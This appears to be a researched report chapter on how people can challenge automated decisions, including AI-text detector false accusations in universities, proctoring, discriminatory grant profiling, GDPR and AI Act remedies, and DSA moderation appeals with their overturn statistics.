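France allocates most first-year places in higher education through a national platform, Parcoursup. Applicants list the programmes they want, and a committee at each programme ranks its applicants. Many committees produce a first ranking with a "local algorithm", which may be little more than a spreadsheet of weighted school marks.

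A 2018 law exempts undergraduate admissions from the general French duty to disclose how an algorithm works, to keep teachers' deliberations confidential. A rejected applicant can still request the criteria and the educational reasons for the rejection. The student union UNEF challenged the exemption after a university refused to disclose its algorithm to the union. On 3 April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the law on condition that, after each admissions round, every institution publishes the criteria it used and states how far an algorithm contributed. The Council also noted that an admissions committee may not base its decision on an algorithm alone.

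Publication after an admissions round comes too late for applicants rejected in that round. It mainly helps next year's applicants and groups that want to look for unfair patterns.

An applicant can dispute a wrong mark in the file, a criterion the programme had not announced, or a committee's failure to consider the application at all. The applicant has one month from the rejection to ask the programme for its reasons, and usually two months to go to an administrative court, which can suspend a decision in urgent cases. The start of term is the more important deadline. Suppose a school entered an applicant's maths mark as 9 out of 20 instead of 19. If she finds the mistake before confirming her application, the school can correct it in minutes. If she finds it in July, the programme may have no places left, and the committee has to work out whether a 19 would have ranked her high enough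 for a place.

### How often AI-text detectors are wrong

AI-text detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text. Their poor reputation goes back to a 2023 study, which *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) summarises. The detectors of the time flagged as AI-written more than 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but less than 10% of essays by native speakers.

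The best commercial detectors are now much better at recognizing text that people wrote without help. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of search engines, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts, and neither made a mistake. However, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200 such texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both products on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were rare when only the label "AI" counted, but GPTZero's became about ten times as common when the label "mixed" also counted and lower-confidence results were accepted.

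A university therefore has to specify which product it uses and what result counts as a flag. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Even corrections by a human editor changed the rates, raising one detector's from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowering another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Pangram and GPTZero were not among the 13, so the findings are mostly evidence against using free or home-made tools.

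It is less clear which students face the greatest risk. The usual explanation for the 2023 result is that non-native speakers choose more predictable words, as language models do. But in Czech, *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers' essays were on average less predictable than native speakers'. Evidence of the risk to autistic students is so far only anecdotal, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper also points out that, whoever the accused student is, a detector gives only a verdict and a probability that nobody can check, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the source of a copied passage.

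The most serious weakness of AI detectors is that they can flag the work of students who write it themselves and then use AI to improve the wording. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model rewrite 642 abstracts of published articles. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After the model polished abstracts from those years, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the rates were 80% and 49%. When the researchers ran the AI versions through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors caught fewer than 4%.

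These were abstracts, not student essays, and the model was told to improve the prose, which goes further than correcting grammar. Some universities would forbid that. But where the rules allow it, the detectors are more likely to flag the work of a student who honestly uses a model this way than that of one who pays for a humaniser.

### Why a small error rate produces many false accusations

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through an AI detector, and AI wrote 5% of them. The detector catches 90% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

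| Invented university | Machine-written | Written by the student | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 190 | 640 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

If $p$ is the share of machine-written essays, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged essays that students wrote themselves is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pd+(1-p)f} = \frac{190}{640} \approx 30\%.$$

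A detector that wrongly flags only 2% of honest essays would therefore be wrong in 30% of the cases it flags. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, there would be 90 correct flags and 198 false ones. If AI wrote 5% of them, as in the original example, but the false-alarm rate were 0.2%, the detector would wrongly flag only 19 students. A lower false-alarm rate thus helps a great deal, but the university can't calculate how likely a flag is to be correct because it doesn't know how many essays AI wrote.

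The result changes even more if some honest students used AI to polish their text, as the rules allowed. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,500 did so, and the detector flagged 40% of their essays, close to the lowest rate that Karr and colleagues found. That would lead to 400 false accusations, plus 170 among the other 8,500 honest students, so most of the flagged students would have done nothing wrong.

The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay. At a rate of 2% per essay, a student who hands in ten essays a year has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. The errors are probably not independent, because people keep their writing style, so some students will face repeated accusations and others none.

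### A university that relied on a detector

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. RNZ (2025) reports that the university used a Turnitin detector, although Turnitin warned that the detector's report should not be the sole basis for action against a student. According to NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating*, students learned of the allegations at the end of the semester, had little time to respond and had to prove their innocence. One nursing student waited six months for a result, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she looked for her first job.

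According to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025), the university told reporters that the published figures were substantially overstated and that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. The dismissal rate is a poor measure of how many students were innocent. Some students whose referrals were dismissed may have cheated without leaving proof, and some innocent students may have lost their cases because they had kept no drafts. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

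Washington State University also cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis's memo to the university's teaching staff, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (2026), lists Berkeley and Colorado State among the universities that had already barred such tools from misconduct cases.

### What ombudsmen and courts have decided

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles student complaints against universities in England and Wales. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that in July 2025 the OIA published summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use. In these cases the OIA examined how the university had reached its finding and left the university to decide whether the student had used AI.

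The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes an autistic student who received a zero for an essay. The student had supplied plans and notes, and said that the AI detector had flagged an earlier essay that the university later accepted as genuine. The panel compared the new essay with the student's other work but did not share all of that evidence, so the student could not comment on it. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

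In another case, the panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the interview transcript and found only that the student had looked up synonyms on Google. It upheld that part of the complaint but accepted a separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person. Another university questioned a student about coursework long after submission, without first sharing any evidence, and then relied on the interview alone. The OIA upheld that complaint in full.

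False references seem stronger evidence than a score because anyone can check them. One postgraduate accused on the basis of false references had sent in the correct sources and earlier drafts, but the university's decision did not explain why these were unconvincing. The university agreed to start again after the OIA raised this. Another student had told the examiners about using AI for a dissertation but had not declared it on the form, and lost the complaint (OIA).

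A New York court went further in January 2026 and annulled a finding itself. *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) concerned an autistic first-year student whose essay scored 100% on Turnitin's AI detector. His professor gave him a zero before meeting him. The academic integrity officer who found him responsible also rejected his appeal, which the judge held made the right to appeal meaningless. The officer had also ignored results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written, and the student had been denied an adviser. Those results were no more reliable than Turnitin's, but a university that relies on one detector has little reason to ignore others. The judgment applied New York law and the university's own rules, so in Europe it is useful only as an example.

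In three rulings from the summer of 2026, the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for student cases, required universities to prove AI fraud beyond reasonable doubt. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes one case in which the judge searched online for three references that the University of Groningen had taken for AI inventions, and found a suitable source for each. The student had said that ChatGPT garbled his bibliography when he asked it to reorganise the list, and an earlier version without the errors supported his account. The court cleared him of fraud but added that a careless bibliography could still lower his mark.

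The other two students lost. One had let AI compile entire bibliographies without making the declaration that her programme in Rotterdam required. The other, from Maastricht, blamed her errors on incomplete notes, but the judge could not find the errors in the notes she submitted. Dated drafts and notes can decide a case for or against the student.

Erasmus Magazine's *New course for highest court* reports that the Council of State has also stopped regarding these sanctions as punishment and now sees them as educational. Students therefore lose some safeguards borrowed from criminal law, such as a warning that they may remain silent and a right to all the documents. The university must still tell them in good time which rule they may have broken, and the standard of proof remains the same. Students can also request their personal data in the file under the GDPR.

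Deadlines for taking a complaint beyond the university differ widely. A Dutch student has six weeks to appeal a university appeals board's decision to the Council of State, according to a decision published by Saxion (2026). In England and Wales, a student has up to 12 months after the university's own procedures end to complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, whose service is free (OIA).

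### Online proctoring

Proctoring software monitors students through their webcams while they take an exam at home, and flags conduct such as looking away from the screen. A student can dispute a flag in the same way as a detector score, except that there is a recording to check. In an appeal at the Dutch Open Universiteit, a student argued that a fraud finding rested on subjective interpretation of the images and that she had not been allowed to see the recording. A recording of a student is her personal data, so she can in principle obtain it under the GDPR even if the exam rules do not mention access.

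In the best-known Dutch case, Robin Pocornie, a student at VU Amsterdam, complained that exam-proctoring software repeatedly failed to recognise her face, which she attributed to her dark skin. She said she had to shine a lamp on herself during exams. She had not been accused of cheating. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, so the university had to prove that the software had not disadvantaged her.

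The university supplied an analysis of the exam sessions, and in October 2023 the Institute concluded that there had been no discrimination through the software. But it also found that the university had handled her complaint carelessly, and that this was itself discriminatory. The Institute's opinions are not binding, but the case shows why the burden of proof matters, since only the university could obtain the data on other students' sessions. A student with this kind of problem should report it on the day of the exam, while the logs still exist and staff can offer another sitting.

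### Student grants

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, selected students for home visits using a risk profile that gave higher scores to younger students, students in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. An investigation for the education ministry concluded in 2024 that this had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background.

A student who lost the larger grant had six weeks to object to DUO and could then go to court. She could argue that she really lived at her address, but she did not know why DUO had selected her, and she could not detect a pattern across thousands of files from her own. Most decisions became final after six weeks.

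In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 people. It cancelled the decisions because the evidence came from a discriminatory selection, and DUO repaid the fines and the grants it had reclaimed without waiting for applications. People who had never objected were repaid on the same terms as those who had gone to court. The government did not re-examine where each student had lived, so some of the money may have gone to people who broke the rules. Identifying them would have meant investigating living arrangements from up to 12 years earlier and making students prove again where they had lived.

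The same approach would help the 180 students who never object after the invented grants office wrongly refuses them. An office can repay people only if it has records of which decisions the faulty rule affected and how to contact the people affected.

### A procedure for misconduct cases

The procedure below mostly follows OIA's *Casework note* on AI and academic misconduct. The time limits are suggestions.

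1. **Notice.** Within ten working days of a suspicion, the university tells the student in writing which rule they may have broken, which passages are in question and why. It names any detector it used and gives the contact details of an independent adviser.
2. **Evidence.** The student receives everything the decision-maker will see, including the detector report, earlier essays used for comparison and file metadata, with an explanation of what the university thinks they show. The student has at least ten working days to reply and to send notes and drafts.
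3. **Hearing.** The student can explain the content of the work and how they prepared it, with an adviser present. The questioner allows for the time since submission, for disability and for language. A student who is too ill to attend can answer in writing.
4. **Decision.** Someone who did not bring the charge decides, and the university has to prove it. The decision explains why the student's evidence was unconvincing and why a milder penalty would not be enough.
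5. **No penalty before the outcome.** Until then the university gives no zero, puts no note on the transcript and lets the student register for the next term.
6. **Review.** A different person hears an appeal. The final letter names the external body that can review the case and the deadline for going there.

The fourth step needs a rule that a detector score is never enough on its own to prove misconduct. English universities generally decide on the balance of probabilities, so misconduct must be more likely than not. In the invented example, about 70% of flagged essays were machine-written, so a panel that knew those figures could find all 640 students guilty based on the score and be wrong about 190 of them. The Dutch standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, would rule this out. Under either standard, a panel should look for evidence about the individual student.

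Universities are most likely to resist the fifth step, because a student might graduate before the hearing. Hearing final-year cases first would usually prevent that. Withholding a result can be as damaging as a penalty if the student is applying for jobs, and being investigated is already hard on students. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) reports on 22 investigated students at two Australian universities. The group is small and its members volunteered, so the finding may not hold for accused students in general.

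Internal appeals can work. In 2026, a University of Houston-Downtown student who had failed after being accused of submitting AI-generated work won on appeal (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*). External review is slower and less likely to help. In 2025, 61% of complaints to the OIA about academic discipline failed outright (OIA, *Trends in complaints*). Of all the complaints the OIA could not accept that year, 70% had come too early, mostly from students tired of waiting for their university.

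### Academic judgement

One objection is that outsiders should not overrule teachers on academic questions. English law bars the OIA from deciding whether a mark is right, and Dutch law excludes court appeals against assessments of a student's knowledge or ability. These limits are sensible because a judge knows less about marketing or European law than the examiner, and if every mark were open to dispute, confident students would gain at the expense of others.

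Whether a student used AI is a question of fact. A lecturer may well recognise that an essay does not sound like the student's other work, and that expertise deserves some weight as evidence. The student should then be able to see the comparison and respond to it. The OIA cannot change a mark, but it does examine whether the marking process was fair.

The objection is weaker still when software gave the mark, because no academic has made a judgement to protect. A student should be able to have a human mark the work. A university could discourage speculative requests by following England's exam boards, which change a mark on review only to correct a marking error, not because a second examiner would have been slightly more generous.

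### Workload

The other objection is that universities lack the staff time for such a careful procedure. The ombudsperson at the University of Victoria in Canada saw 23% more students with academic integrity cases in 2024 than in 2023, many of the cases involving AI, and said decision-makers were struggling to keep up (The Martlet's *Report suggests students being treated unfairly in academic misconduct cases*). If each of the invented university's 640 flags led to a full four-hour procedure, staff would need 2,560 hours.

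Most of that work comes from treating every flag as a case. If a member of staff first spent 15 minutes checking each flagged essay for other evidence, such as invented references, and closed the 400 files that contained only a score, the checks would take 160 hours. Full procedures for the other 240 would take 960 hours, bringing the total to 1,120. Some students who cheated would not be caught, but the university could reduce their number by setting more exams in person or by asking everyone a few questions about their essay, which also avoids singling anyone out.

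A minor first offence may not need a panel. The OIA considers it good practice to respond to such cases with teaching, such as a short course on permitted uses of AI, instead of punishment. But the offer should not depend on a confession, since an innocent student may well confess to avoid months of investigation.

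## Going outside the organisation: regulators, dispute bodies and courts

Internal review leaves some errors in place. In the invented grants office, reviewers uphold 12 of the 60 wrong refusals that students challenge. Those 12 students can turn to courts, regulators, ombudsmen and equality bodies, but most of these cannot award a grant.

To overturn the refusal of a grant, a student usually needs an administrative court or tribunal, which reviews the decision under national law. She has to show that she is entitled to the grant or that the office broke its procedural duties. The court can annul the refusal and in some countries award the grant itself. This is often cheap, and German administrative courts charge no fees in disputes over student aid. A judgment can take more than a year, though courts can order provisional payments in urgent cases. The deadline for filing is much shorter,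 for example six weeks in the Netherlands and one month in Germany. Complaining to another body generally does not extend it, so it is safer to file the court case first.

### Complaints to a supervisory authority

Article 77 of the GDPR lets people complain to a supervisory authority if they think a controller has handled their data unlawfully. They can complain where they live, where they work or where the breach happened. Complaining is normally free and does not require a lawyer. The complainant should describe the breach and attach the decision letter and any correspondence, but does not have to prove harm.

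The authority can order the controller to answer an access request, correct data or provide the human intervention that Article 22(3) guarantees. It can also fine the controller or ban the processing. It cannot award compensation or decide whether a student qualifies for a grant. If no law authorised the invented office's automated refusals, the authority could forbid them to protect next year's applicants, but that would not give grants to the students refused this year.

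Authorities also have some discretion. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that an authority that finds a breach need not impose a fine or another measure if none is necessary to put things right. The case concerned a German savings bank that had disciplined an employee for looking at a customer's data. Under Article 78, a complainant can ask a court to review the authority's decision, and can also sue if the authority ignores the complaint or gives no update on it within three months.

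That period applies to progress reports, and the GDPR sets no deadline for a result. Cross-border cases are especially slow because the authority in the company's main EU country leads the investigation and has to consult the other authorities involved. The Uber complaint, for example, dates from 2020 and led to a decision in 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) is meant to speed up the handling of cross-border GDPR complaints. Authorities should finish ordinary investigations within 15 months and simpler ones within 12, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. Complex cases can take up to 12 months longer, according to the law firm Eubelius's *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*. These limits apply to the lead authority's draft decision, so a dispute between authorities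 can prolong a case beyond them. Complainants also gain a right to be heard and to see preliminary findings.

The regulation applies from 2 April 2027 and only to cross-border cases that begin after that date, as the law firm Matheson points out. It would not help with a complaint about a national grants office.

### Court action and damages under the GDPR

Article 79 lets a person sue the controller directly, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that they can do this while a complaint to the authority is pending. They can usually sue where they live or where the controller is established. They may have to pay court and lawyers' fees, and in many countries the loser also pays the other side's costs. A case that goes to appeal can easily take several years. The court can order the controller to give the person access to their data or to correct it.

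Only a court can order compensation under Article 82. The claimant has to prove a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. The controller then escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

The main rulings on non-material damage, such as distress, began with a case about automated profiling. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings, and a man it had linked to a particular party claimed €1,000 for the upset this caused him. In May 2023 the Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not give a right to compensation, but that national courts may not require the harm to reach a certain level of seriousness.

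Later rulings held that a well-founded fear of data misuse can count as damage, but a purely hypothetical risk cannot. In September 2025, the Court ruled on a case about a bank that had sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person. It accepted that negative feelings such as annoyance can count as damage if the person proves them. It also found that the GDPR itself gives no right to a court order against future breaches, although national law may provide one.

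Compensation has to make good the damage and may not punish the controller. In 2024 the Court accepted that an apology can be enough if it fully compensates for the harm. Payments therefore tend to be small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in November 2024 that €100 could be appropriate for people who had lost control of their Facebook data in a leak.

Suppose one of the 12 students wins her €400-a-month grant after ten months. The grants law entitles her to the €4,000 in arrears. If the office had also broken the GDPR by automating refusals without an authorising law, she could claim compensation for the €150 in interest she paid on a loan and for the distress of nearly losing her room. A student whom the office refused correctly suffered the same breach, but he lost no money because of it, since the office would also have refused him after a lawful assessment. He would have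 to prove that the unlawful processing itself caused him distress.

### The gap in liability law

A person affected by a wrong decision may have no one to sue for breaching the GDPR. For example, if an official relied on a faulty model from an outside provider, the student might want compensation from the provider.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Claimants would still have had to prove damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it later did so. National law therefore still governs these claims, and in some countries, including Germany, it seldom compensates purely financial loss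 caused by carelessness.

The new Product Liability Directive fills only part of the gap. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

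The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely economic loss or discrimination. A patient injured because medical software misread a scan could claim under it, but a student could not claim for the loss of a grant. She might try to claim if the refusal made her clinically depressed, but a product is defective only if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court may doubt that a wrong score makes software defective in this sense.

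### Acting through an association

Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can ask a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain or sue on their behalf. The organisation can also claim compensation for them if national law allows it. Member states may let such organisations act without anyone's mandate, but not to claim compensation. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that an association using this power does not have to identify a particular victim, which helps when people do not know that a decision about them was automated.

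Directive 2020/1828 requires every member state to let approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue businesses on behalf of consumers for breaking certain EU laws, including the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. These organisations can ask a court to stop a practice without proving that anyone suffered a loss or that the business was at fault. They can also seek compensation or refunds, but must then establish what consumers lost.

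If a bank's unlawful scoring cost each of 2,000 customers €60, they would lose €120,000 in total, but it would not make sense for any one of them to hire a lawyer. Under the directive, individual consumers generally do not pay the costs of the action. The organisation bringing the action needs money because such cases tend to take years and it may have to pay the other side's costs if it loses. National law determines whether affected consumers are included automatically or have to sign up.

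The directive applies only to traders, so a public body that awards grants under a statute would normally fall outside it. Some countries have broader laws. In the Netherlands, associations can bring collective claims for damages against the state as well as against companies.

### Market surveillance authorities, equality bodies and ombudsmen

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone, affected or not, complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the Act. The authority can require changes to a system or take it off the market, and infringements can lead to fines. The authority cannot award compensation or order a new decision for the complainant. The Act requires the authority only to take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures. The Act sets no deadline and, unlike the GDPR, gives the complainant no express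 right to learn the outcome.

Most duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so complaints are currently most useful against practices the Act already prohibits, such as a school using AI to infer pupils' emotions from their faces. This has been illegal since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

Equality bodies are a better choice if the complaint is about discrimination. Under two directives that member states had to implement by June 2026, these bodies must help victims free of charge and be able to investigate. If the person supplies facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation generally has to prove that it did not discriminate. Some equality bodies issue binding decisions and others only opinions. In the VU Amsterdam proctoring case, ten months passed between the interim and final opinions. Equality bodies can also take part in court cases.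 EU law prohibits racial discrimination in education and social benefits, but its protection against age or disability discrimination mainly concerns work. Complaints outside these areas may depend on national law.

Ombudsmen investigate maladministration, such as ignored letters or unexplained delays, and usually expect people to have complained to the agency first. Their help is free, and complainants do not need to make legal arguments. They recommend remedies, including apologies and payments, but generally cannot impose them. Some countries have specialised bodies with a similar role for student complaints.

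The European Ombudsman deals only with EU institutions. In one case, the Commission had refused to release a social media company's risk assessment. The Ombudsman received the complaint in September 2024 and found maladministration in its decision of May 2026 (European Ombudsman, 2026).

People can also complain to the Commission that a member state has broken EU law, for instance by failing to implement the Platform Work Directive. The Commission decides whether to act, and the complainant receives no compensation. On 3 December 2026, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission handles such complaints (*Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission's handling of infringement complaints*, 2026).

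### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Because few people go to court over a deleted post, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of online platforms two simpler ways to challenge moderation decisions. These have become the EU's largest working system of this kind. Users can challenge decisions to remove posts, suspend accounts or leave up content that someone has reported. Small companies are mostly exempt.

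The user can first complain to the platform under Article 20. The platform cannot decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. If the original decision was unfounded, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that platforms reversed their decision at least in part in 17.7 million (39%) of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. A few companies dominate that total. Spending one minute on each of the 45.3 million complaints would require about 900 full-time reviewers, so the volume alone does not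 prove that human review is a sham, although the DSA sets no minimum review time.

A complaint process can also be too limited to be useful. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or provide evidence. Meta has since agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The Commission made these commitments binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out.

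Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. In September 2026 there were eleven such bodies, all free to users (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*). The platform pays whether it wins or loses. A body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind the platform, and the user can still go to court.

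Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of these bodies. The user fills in an online form, and the centre asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the platform applied its own rules correctly. Decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre does not decide whether content is illegal, but other bodies do, including Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September.

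Demand is growing fast. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes in that year and 43,000 between October 2025 and September 2026, though the two periods overlap by six months. In the later period, it overturned 74% of the decisions it could review (Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026)).

### What the overturn rates measure

If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may issue a default decision in the user's favour. Without defaults, a platform could block a case by not answering. But a default does not show that the platform was wrong, because nobody has examined the content. In the year to March 2026, 7,378 of the centre's 10,285 decisions were defaults. In the remaining cases, the centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times and upheld it 1,193 times.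 The overturn rate is therefore 59% if defaults are excluded and 88% if they are counted as overturned.

| Appeals Centre Europe decisions, April 2025 to March 2026 | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| All decisions, with defaults counted as overturned | 88% |
| All decisions after review of the content | 59% |
| Reviewed removals of posts | 52% |
| Reviewed account suspensions | 35% |

The last figure comes from fewer than 150 cases, although the centre had accepted more than 5,000 disputes over suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 such disputes. The cases the centre reviewed may not resemble the rest, because a platform may supply content only when it is easy to find or when the platform expects to win.

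User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, has the same problem. Its staff and the software company Tremau report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, 66% of decisions were based on missing information, and almost all of those favoured the user.

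People rarely ask for outside review unless they think they are right, so the reviewed cases are not representative. The overturn rate is therefore higher than the platform's overall error rate, as it is at the invented grants office.

Organisations also file disputes in bulk. Three groups that combat hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and won 68% of their cases. Without those cases, its overturn rate would have been about 54% instead of 59%. These groups look for posts that clearly break the rules, which helps reveal patterns but makes the sample less representative.

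A change in the mix of cases probably explains part of the later rise to 74%, so the rise does not prove that moderation got worse. The centre began accepting disputes about scams in December 2025, and between April and September 2026 it received more eligible disputes about them than about any other policy area. In its first 45 decisions on scams that platforms had left up, it overturned the platform's decision 80% of the time.

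### Winning without a result

Platforms only have to engage with the dispute bodies in good faith, and their cooperation varies greatly. TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta did so in about 13%. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok and less than 7% of those against Meta, Eder and colleagues report. Appeals Centre Europe issued at least 1,000 decisions for the three anti-hate groups but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. It requested over 850 pieces of content from Google between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two.

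The procedure can still resolve a complaint before anyone rules on it. User Rights first gives the platform a chance to reconsider, and 35.8% of its completed cases ended because the platform corrected its own decision. An agency could get the same chance when a complaint reaches an ombudsman or court.

Sullivan and colleagues, who coordinate a working group of platforms, say free access encourages quantity over quality. They cite a laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec in which outside review made moderation more accurate, but complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. A small refundable fee might discourage hopeless cases, and User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible. But the decisions in the experiment were binding, whereas platforms can ignore the decisions of dispute bodies, which makes it hard to justify charging users for them.

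The Commission received an outside study of these problems in November 2026. *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* concludes that the system is operational, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, better data exchange and cooperation in good faith. The Commission has also begun evaluating the DSA, including both kinds of appeal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

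### Choosing a route

| What the person wants | Where to go | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Supervisory authority or court under the GDPR; market surveillance authority for a breach of Article 86 of the AI Act | The AI Act does not guarantee the complainant an answer |
| A new decision from a public body | Administrative court or tribunal | The deadline is often only weeks |
| Human review of a company's solely automated decision | Supervisory authority or court | Article 22(3) of the GDPR has to apply |
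| A restored post or account | The platform, then a certified dispute body or a court | The dispute body's decision is not binding |
| Compensation | Court, alone or through a collective action | The claimant has to prove damage, and small claims may not be worth the cost |
| An end to the use of the system | Supervisory authority, market surveillance authority, or an association's court action | Authorities have discretion, and associations need legal standing and money |

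## Using challenges to find and repair errors in the system

When a reviewer or court corrects one refusal, the software does not change. If the invented grants office refused a student because her municipality was slow to update the population register, it has probably refused others for the same reason and will refuse more next year. But such errors are easier to repair than an official's mistakes, because software treats identical data identically. Once the office knows what caused an error, it can search its database for every other case with the same features.

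The GDPR gives some support for finding and repairing errors without waiting for complaints. Under Article 5, a controller must take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data without delay. Under Recital 71, controllers that profile people should correct the factors that make data inaccurate and minimise the risk of errors.

### From one challenge to a repair

1. **Record.** For each challenge, the office notes the student's ground, the reviewer's reason, the outcome, the data used and the version of the software. A student may complain of unfairness when the real fault is an old address, so the ground and the reason need separate fields.
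2. **Group.** Once a month, someone looks for challenges that share a ground, a municipality, a software version or a reviewer. This has to include failed challenges, because reviewers may have missed the same fault several times.
3. **Trace.** The office enters the correct data and runs the software again. If the result is now right, the data were at fault. If accurate data still give the wrong result, the cause is the rule or, in a trained model, what the model learned from past cases. If the software's output was right, the office looks at what its staff did with it.
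4. **Fix.** The office changes the faulty part and tests the new version on last year's cases, since a change that helps some students can harm others.
5. **Re-decide.** The office finds everyone the fault affected, including people who never complained, and decides their cases again.

The time limit for objecting will usually have passed by the fifth step. National law often lets an authority reopen a final decision in the person's favour, and German social benefits law generally requires this if the decision was unlawful. The office should reopen the cases itself, as the Dutch government did for students, because an invitation to reapply would again miss many people who never objected.

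Organisations can easily neglect to record challenges and group them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch municipality whose caseworkers use a rule-based program called Avola to assess welfare claims. Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the file. The municipality's assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights gave no error rate, explaining that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", but it had no basis for calling them marginal without counting them. The researchers concluded that staff might be settling complaints one by one, in which case nobody would see a pattern or ask the developer for a change. They built this scenario from documents and workshops with a handful of participants, and did not observe such a failure.

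### How parents' calls led to a repair

Complaints about HMRC's child benefit checks led it to repair the whole process. HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment, but those decisions were based on a computer match with travel records.

HMRC handled 132 calls about the checks in the week of 15 September 2025 and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. Much of the increase came from the growing number of open enquiries, but calls per 100 enquiries also rose, from 4 to 16. Members of parliament passed on complaints, and journalists reported that the checks had treated short trips abroad as emigration (The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*). The number of formal complaints did not increase. HMRC counted those for child benefit as a whole, which goes to 6.9 million families, so a fault affecting a few thousand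 could easily go unnoticed in the total.

HMRC then searched for people affected by the same fault. It checked payroll records for all open enquiries and by mid-November had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments. Other parents could confirm by phone that they still lived in the UK, without sending documents.

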